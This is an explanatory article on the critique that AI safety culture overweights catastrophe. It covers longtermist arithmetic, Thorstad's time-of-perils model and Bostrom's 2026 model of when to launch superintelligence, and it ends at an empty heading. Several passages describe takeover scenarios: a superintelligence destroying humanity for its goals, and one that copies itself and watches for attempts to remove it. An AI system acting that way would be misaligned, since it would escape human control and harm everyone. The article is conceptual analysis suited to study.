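# The critique that AI safety culture overweights catastrophe and undervalues present goods

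## The two complaints and who makes them

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Most of the researchers, policy workers and writers in the field worry above all about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. Critics, including some in the field, think this worry has crowded out present goods, meaning what people alive now have or could soon have. Present goods include both the benefits of new technology and ordinary life as people already live it, and a critic who cares about one may care little about the other. The critique is therefore two complaints, made by different people with nearly opposite demands.

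### The AI safety field

AI safety grew out of two overlapping communities. The rationalists, who study how to reason well under uncertainty, gathered around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings and the web forum LessWrong, with a centre in Berkeley, California. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. According to Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*, effective altruism steered a good deal of talent and money into early AI safety research, and many of the field's best-known figures still speak at effective altruist conferences and share the movement's donors. AI safety and effective altruism remain distinct, though outsiders rarely see the difference.

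AI safety researchers worry most about losing control to superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Michael Nielsen (2026) summarizes the argument in *Which Future?*. A superintelligence becomes extremely powerful and destroys humanity, without malice, because doing so is convenient for its goals, much as people have wiped out other species. The field's usual technical answer is alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Nielsen treats loss of control as one case of a broader problem. He is most concerned that superintelligence would speed up the discovery of "recipes for ruin", technologies that are cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity.

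The label "anti-technology", which critics often apply to people who hold such fears, fits badly. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Helen Toner (2025), who has her own objections to the field's taste for central control, describes a crowd of early adopters who admire the industrial revolution and like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff. *Transhumanism and AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI safety experts to civil engineers, whom nobody calls "anti-bridge" for making sure that bridges stay up. The essay also ties the field to transhumanism, the hope of using technology to carry people beyond their present biological limits. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* makes the same connection as an accusation, charging Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares with hiding a "radical transhumanist agenda" behind their warnings.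 Both sympathetic and hostile writers, then, think many leading figures in the field would welcome a world transformed by technology. Those figures disagree with the AI companies mainly about when to build it and under what safeguards.

### The complaint about benefits

Advanced AI could bring faster medical research, longer lives and higher incomes. If it is delayed, people alive now will go longer without these benefits, and some will die before receiving them. Critics who make the benefits complaint say people in AI safety give this loss too little weight and therefore ask for too much caution.

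Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work, is one of the critique's main proponents. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a running series of short posts, he writes that he expects AI regulation to overshoot the optimal level. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the idea of existential risk, published a model in 2026 of how long to wait for superintelligence if only people who already exist count. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI who calls himself "one of the x-risk people", attacked effective altruists' risk estimates and the state of their movement in a thread of advice to them. The three hold different views. Barnett would be content to let even unaligned AIs have some control of the future, whereas Achiam wants to reduce existential risk with the safety practices that other engineering professions already use. The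 complaint also differs from accelerationism, the view that AI development should go faster, or at least that nobody should slow it, because a person can think that the field discounts the benefits of AI and still favour some delay.

Benefit and danger are hard to separate because they often come from the same knowledge. Nielsen's example is the design of viruses. Modified viruses already deliver gene therapies such as Zolgensma, which treats spinal muscular atrophy. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, trained a biological AI model called Evo 2 on sequence data from roughly 128,000 genomes, but left out every virus that infects eukaryotes, the branch of life that includes humans. As a result, the model performs very badly when a user asks it for a virus that infects people. But the institute released the model openly, and Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that anyone could undo the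 safeguard by training it further on the missing viruses. Developers of gene therapies have a strong commercial reason to do so, since they need viruses that enter human cells and evade the immune system. The same training could help someone design a pandemic, but a rule against it could deprive patients of a treatment.

Some critics outside the field also say that it neglects living people. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to such charges, reports that Torres objects to Bostrom's argument that very tiny reductions in the risk of extinction outweigh the certain death of many people who now exist. Other critics point to harms that AI already causes. Transformer lists women humiliated by faked sexual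 images, graduates facing a broken job market, and content moderators in Nairobi who view traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. These critics share Barnett's premise that people alive now get too little weight, but most of their remedies would restrain AI companies, which is close to the opposite of what he wants.

### The complaint about familiarity

A familiar world is one that changes slowly enough for people to understand it, plan in it and keep what they value. Critics who make the familiarity complaint say that AI builders and many safety researchers think about two outcomes, extinction and a wonderfully transformed future, and barely notice that both would end life as people know it. Katja Grace, who works on AI forecasting at the research group AI Impacts, worried in a short 2023 post that many things she likes would probably vanish even if humanity survives.

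Nikola Jurkovic, another member of the field, describes a similar feeling in *Mourning a life without AI* (2025). While looking at his winter boots, he thought that he would probably never buy another pair, because the world as he knows it may not last a decade. He had hoped to raise a family in a world like the present one. He grants that technology might one day let him live out that wish in a simulation, but finds that it "just isn't the same". He also believes that AI has improved his prospects on average, because he sees some chance of living for billions of years in a utopia, and even a modest chance of so long a life outweighs everything else in the calculation. Still, he would be very scared to press a button with a 60 percent chance of killing him and a 15 percent chance of sending him to that utopia.

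Some people in AI safety would reply that they already defend the world people know. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, a post addressed partly to the political right, describes keeping AI from disempowering humanity as conservative "in the most fundamental sense". Dead or powerless people can indeed preserve nothing, but this reply leaves most of the complaint unanswered, because even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could make skills, careers and plans obsolete within a few years.

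The two complaints would still conflict if researchers solved alignment tomorrow and the risk of extinction fell to zero. Someone moved by the benefits complaint would then want superintelligence as soon as possible, while someone moved by the familiarity complaint would think the trouble was just beginning. They would also disagree about a pause, meaning a deliberate delay in training or deploying the most capable AI systems. A pause would deprive the first person of years of progress but give the second more years of a life that makes sense. Telling the field to care more about the present is therefore of little use without saying which part of the present is at stake.

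### What "overweights" means

To say that someone overweights catastrophe is to claim that there is a right weight. In the simplest calculation, that weight is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be, which is then compared with the value of whatever the precaution gives up. Barnett assumes some such standard in writing of an "optimal level" of regulation. People can reach different answers because they assign different probabilities or values. They can also go wrong when temperament or group pressure biases their judgement.

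Two people with the same values can take opposite sides on a policy just because they estimate a risk differently. Suppose two friends with identical values, Ana and Ben, both believe that a five-year pause would halve the risk of catastrophe from AI. They also agree that the resulting delayed cures and lost income would be as bad as a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. Ana puts the risk without a pause at 1 percent, so she opposes a pause because it would remove only half a percentage point of risk. Ben puts the risk at 20 percent, so he supports a pause because it would remove ten points. On these invented figures, a pause is worthwhile only if the risk without it is above 4 percent. Someone who overheard the friends arguing might well conclude, wrongly, that Ben is timid or that Ana does not care about future generations.

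Actual estimates differ by more than that. In *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, Mowshowitz (2024) quotes Achiam as putting the chance that everyone is dead within ten years at one in a million. Achiam adds that anyone who sees a 5 to 10 percent chance or more that human-level AI will immediately and intentionally kill everyone is "absolutely not thinking clearly". Mowshowitz replies that nobody's model of the future is reliable enough to support a figure as low as one in a million. He concedes, however, that the claim is narrow, because it excludes scenarios in which people are still alive in ten years but can no longer be saved.

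In the comments on Jurkovic's post, a disagreement about probabilities at first looked like one about values. A commenter told him that the subtitle of his newsletter, which says that he won't get to raise a family because of AI, should say that he doesn't *want* to. The commenter argued that parents have always raised children for a world unlike their own. They then compared estimates. Jurkovic put the chance of doom at about two in three. The commenter put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at roughly 1 percent, and the chance that it would kill everyone within a century of being built at 5 percent. Multiplying the commenter's figures gives at most a 1 in 2,000 chance that superintelligence kills everyone in the next 20 years. Jurkovic thinks that outcome is more likely than not. The commenter thought it very unlikely that his family would die in that time, and called this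 the crux of whether he could raise one.

One part of the commenter's case still held after the exchange. Anyone who puts the risk below 50% can still expect to see a child grow up, and even Jurkovic's figures leave some chance of it.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same odds. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and in its strong form the main one, so a longtermist will sacrifice far more to avoid extinction than someone concerned mainly with people alive today. This difference reflects a division in moral philosophy. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, while the impersonal view also counts the welfare of people who may or may not come to exist. Barnett expects unaligned AIs to be conscious and sees little reason to think them less deserving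 of life and liberty than humans, so he sees less of a loss in a future that they partly control. Attitudes to suffering also differ. Another reader of Jurkovic's post would refuse to press his button if it carried any chance of a thousand years of torture, even with a 99.99 percent chance of utopia.

Bias is the hardest of the three to establish. Transformer cites a survey from about 2024 in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named the field's big mistakes, and their main complaints were "overly theoretical argumentation" and "being too insular". The sample is small, and these complaints are about how the field argues and whom it listens to. Insularity could explain an inflated estimate of risk, but someone must first show that the estimate is inflated. Nielsen notes that intuitions about how vulnerable the world is depend heavily on prior expertise, which could mean that some specialists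 know something others don't, or that their training leads them to see danger everywhere. Group pressure may also push towards building AI. Daniel Filan, one of the experts surveyed, compared the field's position to a world in which people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Opponents of regulation have their own interests too. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI executives and venture capitalists, has reported raising more than $75 million.

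### Chronology

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste", an early paper on the losses from delaying technology, in 2003. LessWrong opened in 2009, and the effective altruism movement adopted its name in 2011. *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 and helped motivate the founding of OpenAI the following year.

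OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Yudkowsky warned of human extinction in *TIME*. Also that year, part of the field pressed for government licences to train frontier models, and Grace published her post. Toner's essay followed in May 2025, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September.

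In 2026 the argument turned to the pace of AI development. Nielsen published his essay in February, and Bostrom published his model of how long to wait that year. In March protesters outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco called on the heads of AI companies to commit to pausing if everyone else does. On 10 April an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the activist group PauseAI condemned the violence.

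## Why counting future generations makes present benefits look small

Ana and Ben, the two friends who disagreed about a pause, agreed that five years of delay would be as bad as a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. A longtermist would probably say they greatly overstate the harm of delay. If humanity survives, people could live good lives for millions or billions of years, and five years of delayed cures and lost income are tiny compared with that total. Philosophers worked out this reasoning long before anyone proposed pausing AI, and it explains much of the suspicion that AI safety neglects people alive today.

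### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an argument that seems to favour developing technology quickly. Stars are giving off energy that nobody uses, and an advanced civilisation could use it to support people. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. If each could sustain ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. Utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, would therefore seem to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technological development.

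But human choices could plausibly change the date of settlement by only years or decades, which is little compared with the billions of years that galaxies last. Extinction would prevent settlement altogether. Bostrom therefore concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

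Suppose the future could last a billion years, each as good as the last. Adding one percentage point to the chance of getting that future is then worth ten million years. A five-year pause loses five of the billion years, and it makes up for that loss if it lowers existential risk by one part in 200 million. On Bostrom's arithmetic, even the half percentage point of risk that Ana expected a pause to remove is worth five million years of delay, so she should support the pause as firmly as Ben does.

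The deaths of living people count in full in this sum, but they look small because so many other lives count too. The result assumes that welfare adds up across people, however many there are, and that a good year counts about the same whenever it comes. Bostrom thought the conclusion could hold even if later years were discounted somewhat, but a steady discount would overturn it. At 1 percent a year, if every year is equally good, the whole future is worth about 100 times the present year, so cutting risk by one percentage point is worth about as much as avoiding one year of delay. Utilitarians commonly reject such discounting because they see no reason why pain should matter less for happening later.

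### Strong longtermism

Bostrom's argument was about one choice, between speed and safety. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) extended it to the most important choices people face, including how a society spends its money and which careers individuals choose. They argue that the best options in these cases are also the best, or nearly the best, for the far future (everything after roughly the next 100 years), and do much more good then than in the near future.

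In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill compare spending on AI safety with a benchmark for near-term benefits, distributing bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They assume at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1 percent of such catastrophes. Each $100 then lowers existential risk by one in a trillion. Because they expect the future to contain at least 10²⁴ people, that reduction saves a trillion lives in expectation. Even if humanity never leaves Earth and only 10¹⁴ people are still to come, $100 saves 100 lives in expectation, 4,000 times as many as bednets would.

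On the smallest estimate of the future population, further spending on asteroid detection would do far less good than spending on bednets, and spending on pandemics would do slightly less. The argument then depends on AI safety, which still comes out ahead but has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence for its cost-effectiveness.

They also consider the worry that the effects of anything done today will fade long before the far future. They answer that some conditions, once reached, last extremely long. Extinction is the clearest example. Another would be a world ruled by a superintelligence that can copy itself, never ages and watches for any attempt to remove it. Making such an outcome less likely could matter for as long as the outcome would have lasted.

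Greaves and MacAskill, who defend strong longtermism, think one can find the best options by first considering only the far future. They deny that near-future benefits are small in any absolute sense. But on their approach, a new cancer drug's benefits to people alive now might matter mainly for choosing between options that are about equally good for the far future.

Justifying a pause takes a further step. Greaves and MacAskill compare ways of doing good that cause no net harm in the near future. A donation to safety research easily meets that condition, but a pause might not, if delayed cures harm living people more than the reduced danger helps them. What would be best also differs from what anyone is obliged to do, a gap Mogensen discusses in *Staking Our Future*. Greaves and MacAskill try to close it with a principle, quoted in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, that people ought to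 choose a nearly best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and no serious moral constraint stands in the way. A patient waiting for a drug could fairly dispute that a pause would be a minor sacrifice.

### If future people have no claim to exist

On the person-affecting view, most of the billion years don't count toward the sum. Extinction harms the people it kills, but not those who would have been born later, because they never exist.

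Bostrom considered this view in the same 2003 paper. If nobody alive then would live to enjoy the settled galaxies, six billion people would each lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He considered that loss broadly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but not the top priority. But technology might halt ageing within the lifetime of some people now living. Those people would benefit from its arriving soon, and would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom's classic argument for safety therefore already contained much of the complaint about neglected benefits.

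Greaves and MacAskill reply that their case does not depend on adding people to the world, because one can instead try to improve the lives of a future population whose size is roughly fixed (summarised in Southan 2022). Suppose an authoritarian government builds superintelligence first and uses it to enforce its ideology for as long as civilisation lasts. Someone who sees no value in creating extra people can still want to spare later generations from that regime.

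This reply works better for tyranny than for extinction, because extinction leaves no later generations to help. It also won't persuade someone who holds the strictest person-affecting view. Large policies change who meets whom and which children are born, so the people living under the better government would be different people from those who would have lived under the tyranny. On the strict view, then, avoiding the tyranny makes hardly anyone better off. Many people find that hard to accept, since it also suggests that a government that buries nuclear waste carelessly might harm none of the people the waste poisons in the year 2400.

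### If the danger never ends

David Thorstad, a philosopher now at Vanderbilt University, accepts the longtermist's moral assumptions for the sake of argument but questions whether humanity can expect to last a billion years. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) begins with a model in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20 percent, humanity can expect only about four more centuries' worth of value, and its chance of lasting a billion years is practically zero.

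Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth *f* centuries of value, whatever the risk was to begin with, so even removing the risk completely is worth just one century. Suppose someone halves this century's risk from 20 to 10 percent. The chance of survival rises by ten percentage points, and survival brings an expected five centuries of value, this one and four more, so the gain is half a century. If the risk instead starts at 2 percent and falls to 1, the chance of survival rises by only one point, but survival brings an expected 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century.

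When risk reduction is measured in percentage points, pessimism about the risk weakens the case for reducing it. Bostrom values a one-point reduction at over ten million years, but it is worth only five years if the risk stays at 20 percent in every later century. Even if the value of each century grows with the square of its distance from now, reducing a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth less than five present centuries, while reducing a 0.2 percent risk by a tenth is worth almost 50,000. The belief that humanity is in grave danger, and will remain so, therefore undercuts the argument that reducing the danger has astronomical value.

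Longtermists reply that the danger will pass. Under what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through a dangerous period. His calculations show that the value of reducing risk now depends heavily on the details of this hypothesis. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 percent to 18 percent, as a multiple of the present century's value. Risk stays at 20 percent a century for the rest of the dangerous period.

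| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing existential risk now has great value only if the dangerous period is short and humanity is almost completely safe afterwards. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting both. Humanity may grow wiser, but he sees no sign of a large enough change. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but he thinks pessimists about existential risk fear technology more than consumption, and technology could keep adding new dangers. Settlements on other planets would protect against asteroids, but he doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence able to take over Earth.

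He leaves aside the possibility that matters most to the AI safety field, that advanced AI might end the danger by managing every other risk. If so, the dangerous period could be short, and getting AI right could secure a very long future. But then even longtermists would have a reason to avoid delay, because it would leave humanity exposed for longer to engineered pandemics and other threats that a safe superintelligence could prevent.

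Longtermists also don't need to be confident that the danger will pass. Suppose it lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in a million per century. By Thorstad's formula, the same cut of a tenth is worth about 16,000 centuries, so even a 1 percent chance that this is right gives the cut an expected value of about 160 centuries. Thorstad addresses this kind of reply in a forum comment, where he writes that giving the hypothesis a probability of one in 100,000 would reduce the longtermist's advantage by five orders of magnitude. In his example that still leaves a factor of ten billion, which he hopes to reduce by combining several objections. His model refutes the claim that high risk alone makes safety overwhelmingly important, but it doesn't determine how much weight to give the possibility that the centuries after AI will be safe.

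### If tiny chances justify any sacrifice

If 10²⁴ people are still to come, lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point saves ten quadrillion lives in expectation, more than a million times the number of people alive. With stakes this large, almost any chance of helping, however speculative, seems to justify almost any sacrifice in the present. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and Torres objects to Bostrom's argument on this ground. Greaves and MacAskill say their own case may depend on how one treats very small probabilities.

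One reply is that the probabilities are not so tiny. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People wear seat belts to guard against smaller risks on a single drive. A rule for ignoring small chances is also hard to state. If a government ignored every risk below one in a million, it could dismiss a serious hazard by dividing it into enough small ones.

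These replies support AI safety efforts when the probabilities involved are large enough to matter in ordinary life. They give weaker support for demanding a costly pause because it might lower the risk by one part in 200 million. Nobody can estimate the effect of a pause that finely, and a badly designed one could easily raise the risk by more than that.

Some moral views reject adding up benefits across people. Many people would save one person's life rather than cure any number of headaches, because no single headache gives its sufferer a claim that competes with a life. Karri Heikkinen, in a paper for the Global Priorities Institute, argues that strong longtermism conflicts with such views because of the principle about high stakes. A dying patient may have a strong claim to a treatment, while each of countless future people gains only a minute chance of benefit from withholding it. If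 weak claims can't combine to outweigh a strong one, the number of future people isn't enough to justify withholding the treatment.

### Whether living people are reason enough

Many people who worry about AI think they can avoid the dispute over how to count future generations. Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, told readers under about 50 that unaligned AI might kill them and everyone they know. People do not need to value descendants in the year 30,000 to want to prevent that. Matthew Yglesias similarly says in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* that curbing existential risk is important even without big philosophical ideas.

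A 10 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, more than the population of Europe. But this argument depends far more on the odds than Bostrom's does. At Achiam's estimate of one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000.

Greaves and MacAskill's own figures help show how much the case for AI safety depends on counting future generations. Suppose that $1 billion prevents 1 percent of AI catastrophes, that each would kill everyone, and that only the 8 billion people alive count. At a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, the money saves 80,000 expected lives, while spending it on bednets would save 250,000. At a 1 percent risk it saves 800,000, and at a 10 percent risk 8 million. AI safety saves more expected lives than bednets once the risk exceeds about 0.3 percent. The assumption about what $1 billion achieves is a guess, and bednets mostly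 save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. Still, anyone who puts the risk at several percent has a strong reason to fund safety research even without longtermism. Thorstad says his argument does little to challenge safety work that is justified by its benefits to people now alive.

Alexander thinks the two outlooks rarely disagree in practice, and he had to invent an example where they do. One option certainly saves a billion people from poverty. The other has a 1 percent chance of preventing a war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, someone who counts only those 10 billion people is indifferent between the options, while a longtermist strongly prefers the chance to prevent the war. Alexander doubts that anyone will face such a choice.

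Commenters on his post found more realistic differences. For people alive today, a pandemic that kills everyone is only slightly worse than one that kills 99 percent. For a longtermist it is vastly worse, so refuges for a few survivors become much more valuable. Longtermism can also favour reckless gambles that few people who value the world they know would take. One commenter observed that a longtermist who simply adds up welfare would give up five billion safe years on Earth for a 1 percent chance of a glorious future among the stars and a 99 percent chance of extinction.

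Longtermists and people who care mainly about their own generation differ most over delay. Safety research takes little from living people, but during a pause some of them could die before AI was able to save them. MacAskill warned in a reply to Alexander that people who care mainly about their own generation might hear how much aligned AI could do for them, judge the risk small by comparison, and become accelerationists. A longtermist with the same estimate of the risk might still want to wait. For everyone else, the case for a pause depends on how many people would die waiting and how quickly AI would become safer, a trade-off that Bostrom modelled in 2026.

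## How long to wait if only living people count

Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper gave longtermists an argument for putting safety far ahead of speed. In his February 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he revisits that choice, asking when superintelligence should arrive if the only aim is to give people who already exist long and good lives. Under many of the assumptions he tries, existing people should accept a substantial risk of extinction and wait a few years at most.

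In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not, all things considered, endorse the person-affecting view that only living people matter. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. He had also planned to work out the best timing for reducing existential risk, but left that out because the paper was already long.

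### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that opponents of superintelligence sometimes make, because refusing to play roulette keeps a person safe, but without superintelligence people will still die of disease, ageing and other causes, as about 170,000 do every day. Without surgery, the heart patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up, and he can expect to live only some months. Surgery might kill him at once or give him many healthy years. He could also wait for a more skilful surgeon and risk dying first.

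For this comparison, Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would lower everyone's mortality hazard, the chance per year of dying, to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 percent a year, and someone who faced it permanently would live 1,400 years on average. He calls the figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, which kill young people too. But nobody has yet stopped human ageing, and most of the paper's striking numbers depend on superintelligence doing so.

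### Now or never

The simplest version of the model has two options: launch superintelligence today or never launch it. Bostrom assumes that without it, the average living person has another 40 years to live. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x* and otherwise gives people an average of 1,400 more years, life expectancy after the launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

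The general rule uses the mortality hazard without superintelligence, m₀, and the hazard after a successful launch, m₁. If a hazard stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by the hazard, so 40 years corresponds to an m₀ of 2.5 percent. The rule also allows life to get better as well as longer, with q₀ for the quality of a year before the launch and q₁ for its quality afterwards. Launching at once raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if the risk is below

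1 − (q₀ m₁)/(q₁ m₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises only from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. Assuming a smaller gain in lifespan changes it much more. If superintelligence cures some diseases but not ageing, and people live another 60 years instead of 40, the threshold falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

A 33 percent risk is still very high, and the case for accepting it depends heavily on the assumption that the alternative is never having superintelligence. Someone who would take that risk rather than give up superintelligence forever might gladly wait ten years to reduce it to 5 percent.

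### When to stop waiting

Bostrom next assumes that safety research steadily lowers the risk of a launch. Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by a tenth each year, to 45 percent after one year. Waiting that year raises a person's chance of living 1,400 years by five percentage points, which adds 70 years to their life expectancy, and they also get one more ordinary year. But they have a 2.5 percent chance of dying during the year and losing a 50 percent chance of 1,400 years, an average loss of 17.5 years. The expected gain is larger than the loss, so the person should wait.

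Waiting becomes less attractive as the risk falls. Cutting a small risk by a tenth saves fewer lives than cutting a large one by a tenth, and anyone who dies during the wait loses a better chance of a long life. When the risk reaches 18.6 percent, the gain and loss in life expectancy from waiting another year are equal, at about 28.5 years each, so people should launch at that point.

To put this generally, let *p* be the risk at a given moment and *s* the yearly rate at which safety research reduces it. Waiting slightly longer is worthwhile if

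1 + *ps*/m₁ > m₀(1 − *p*)/m₁.

The left side is the value per year of ordinary life and a safer launch. The right side is what people lose by dying before the launch. Multiplying through by m₁ and collecting the terms in *p* shows that people should wait while the risk is above

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + *s*)

and launch when it falls to that level.

An appendix to the paper gives the same rule as a waiting time, (1/*s*) × ln[p₀(m₀ + *s*)/(m₀ − m₁)], where p₀ is today's risk and ln is the natural logarithm. If the risk shrinks by 10 percent each year, *s* is about 10.5 percent as a continuous rate. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, the wait is then 9.4 years, which matches Bostrom's figure. Launching immediately would give people an average of 700 more years of life. Waiting 9.4 years would raise that to about 910, even though a fifth of them would die before the launch.

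One commenter feared that a society rerunning the model every year would keep finding the same delay and never launch. That doesn't happen, because the rule is to launch when the risk falls to a certain level, not on a set date. After five years the risk is closer to that level, and only about four years of waiting remain.

The wait can be short when safety research is either very slow or very fast. From a starting risk of 50 percent, people should launch at once if research lowers the risk by only 1 percent a year, because waiting would add more risk of death than the research removed. If research lowers it by 90 percent a year, they should wait 1.7 years, because most of the risk is soon gone. The waits are longest when the starting risk is very high and research is slow but still useful. With a starting risk of 80 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the wait is 14.3 years. Bostrom's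 table gives the same figure for a starting risk of 95 percent, which must be a mistake, since his formula gives about 31 years.

The rule also applies to Ana and Ben, the friends who disagreed about a five-year pause. They thought a pause would halve the risk. Ana, who puts the risk at 1 percent, should want an immediate launch. Ben, who puts it at 20 percent, should want to wait about two years. For him, waiting all five years would be very slightly worse than not pausing. Nikola Jurkovic, who put the chance of doom at about two in three, should want to wait 12 years if research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year. So someone that pessimistic has reason to support a long delay even if only living people count.

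The model probably overstates how many people would die during a wait. A constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year gives the right life expectancy, 40 years, but most living people are young and will die decades from now. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8 percent of the world's population. With that rate in the formula, the best wait from a starting risk of 50 percent grows from 9.4 years to nearly 20, and the risk at launch falls to about 6 percent. The death rate would rise as the people waiting grew older, so the best wait is somewhere between those two lengths.

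### What lengthens or shortens the wait

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table gives the best wait when safety research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: lifespan only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
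| Life is twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting future years lengthens the wait, because most of the benefit from AI would come centuries from now, while an AI catastrophe would take away the next few decades of people's lives. Someone who values each year 3 percent less than the one before has less reason to risk those decades for a chance to be alive in the year 3000.

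A better quality of life shortens the wait, but only up to a point. If life after the launch is ten times as good as now, people facing a 50 percent risk should still wait 4.1 years, and even an infinitely good life would justify a wait of about 3.6. However good the prize, people still want the best chance of reaching it. A large gain in quality also reverses the effect of discounting, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. When life after the launch is twice as good, raising the discount rate from 3 to 5 percent shortens the wait from 6.7 to 5.7 years. (These quality weights are a rough stand-in for higher incomes, which the economist Charles Jones models directly.)

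With diminishing returns, each further year of life adds less value than the one before. Bostrom observes that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years. He draws on estimates from health economics to model the value of a life as proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. A life 35 times as long is then about 14 times as valuable, so the now-or-never threshold drops only from 97 to 93 percent.

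That curve may still overstate people's willingness to take risks. It implies that someone with 40 years left would accept a coin flip between dying today and living another 102 years, which many people would surely refuse. Estimates based on ordinary lifespans also provide little evidence about how anyone would value a thousand extra years, since nobody has had them.

None of these changes makes a launch safe by ordinary standards. Even with all of them included, if the risk starts at 50 percent, people still launch when the chance that everyone dies is about one in five.

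### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the model so far, safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom expects it to speed up once a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists. Until then, researchers must study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Afterwards, they can test the system itself in a restricted setting and use its abilities in their research. The easy discoveries would run out after a while, and progress would slow again.

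He illustrates this burst with research that lowers the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for nearly four months, then 25 percent a year for the following year, cutting the risk almost in half overall. Suppose the system will be ready in five years, and research in the meantime lowers a 50 percent risk by 5 percent a year. The risk is about 39 percent when the system is ready, and the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the burst ends, which brings the risk to about 20 percent. The best pause is under four months if the starting risk is 5 percent, and five years if it is 95 percent.

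In the model, hurrying would often be best if people could also choose how soon the system was ready. With the same 50 percent starting risk, the best plan is to build the system immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before it would otherwise have been ready. This plan skips five years of slow safety research, so the risk at launch is about 26 percent instead of 20. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then slow down before releasing it.

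The advice to hurry depends on the size of the burst, which is a guess. If safety research went no faster with the finished system than before, there would be no safety reason to rush towards it. Someone would also have to hold back a finished system of enormous value while rivals caught up. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to spend its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends automatically when competitors catch up. But he admits that any current lead is only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses his model recommends.

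Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, work could move to less careful countries, or a temporary ban could become permanent. A ban could become permanent even if everyone still meant to launch someday, which he compares to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. For such reasons, he says the analysis supports no particular policy on its own.

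### Testing before launch

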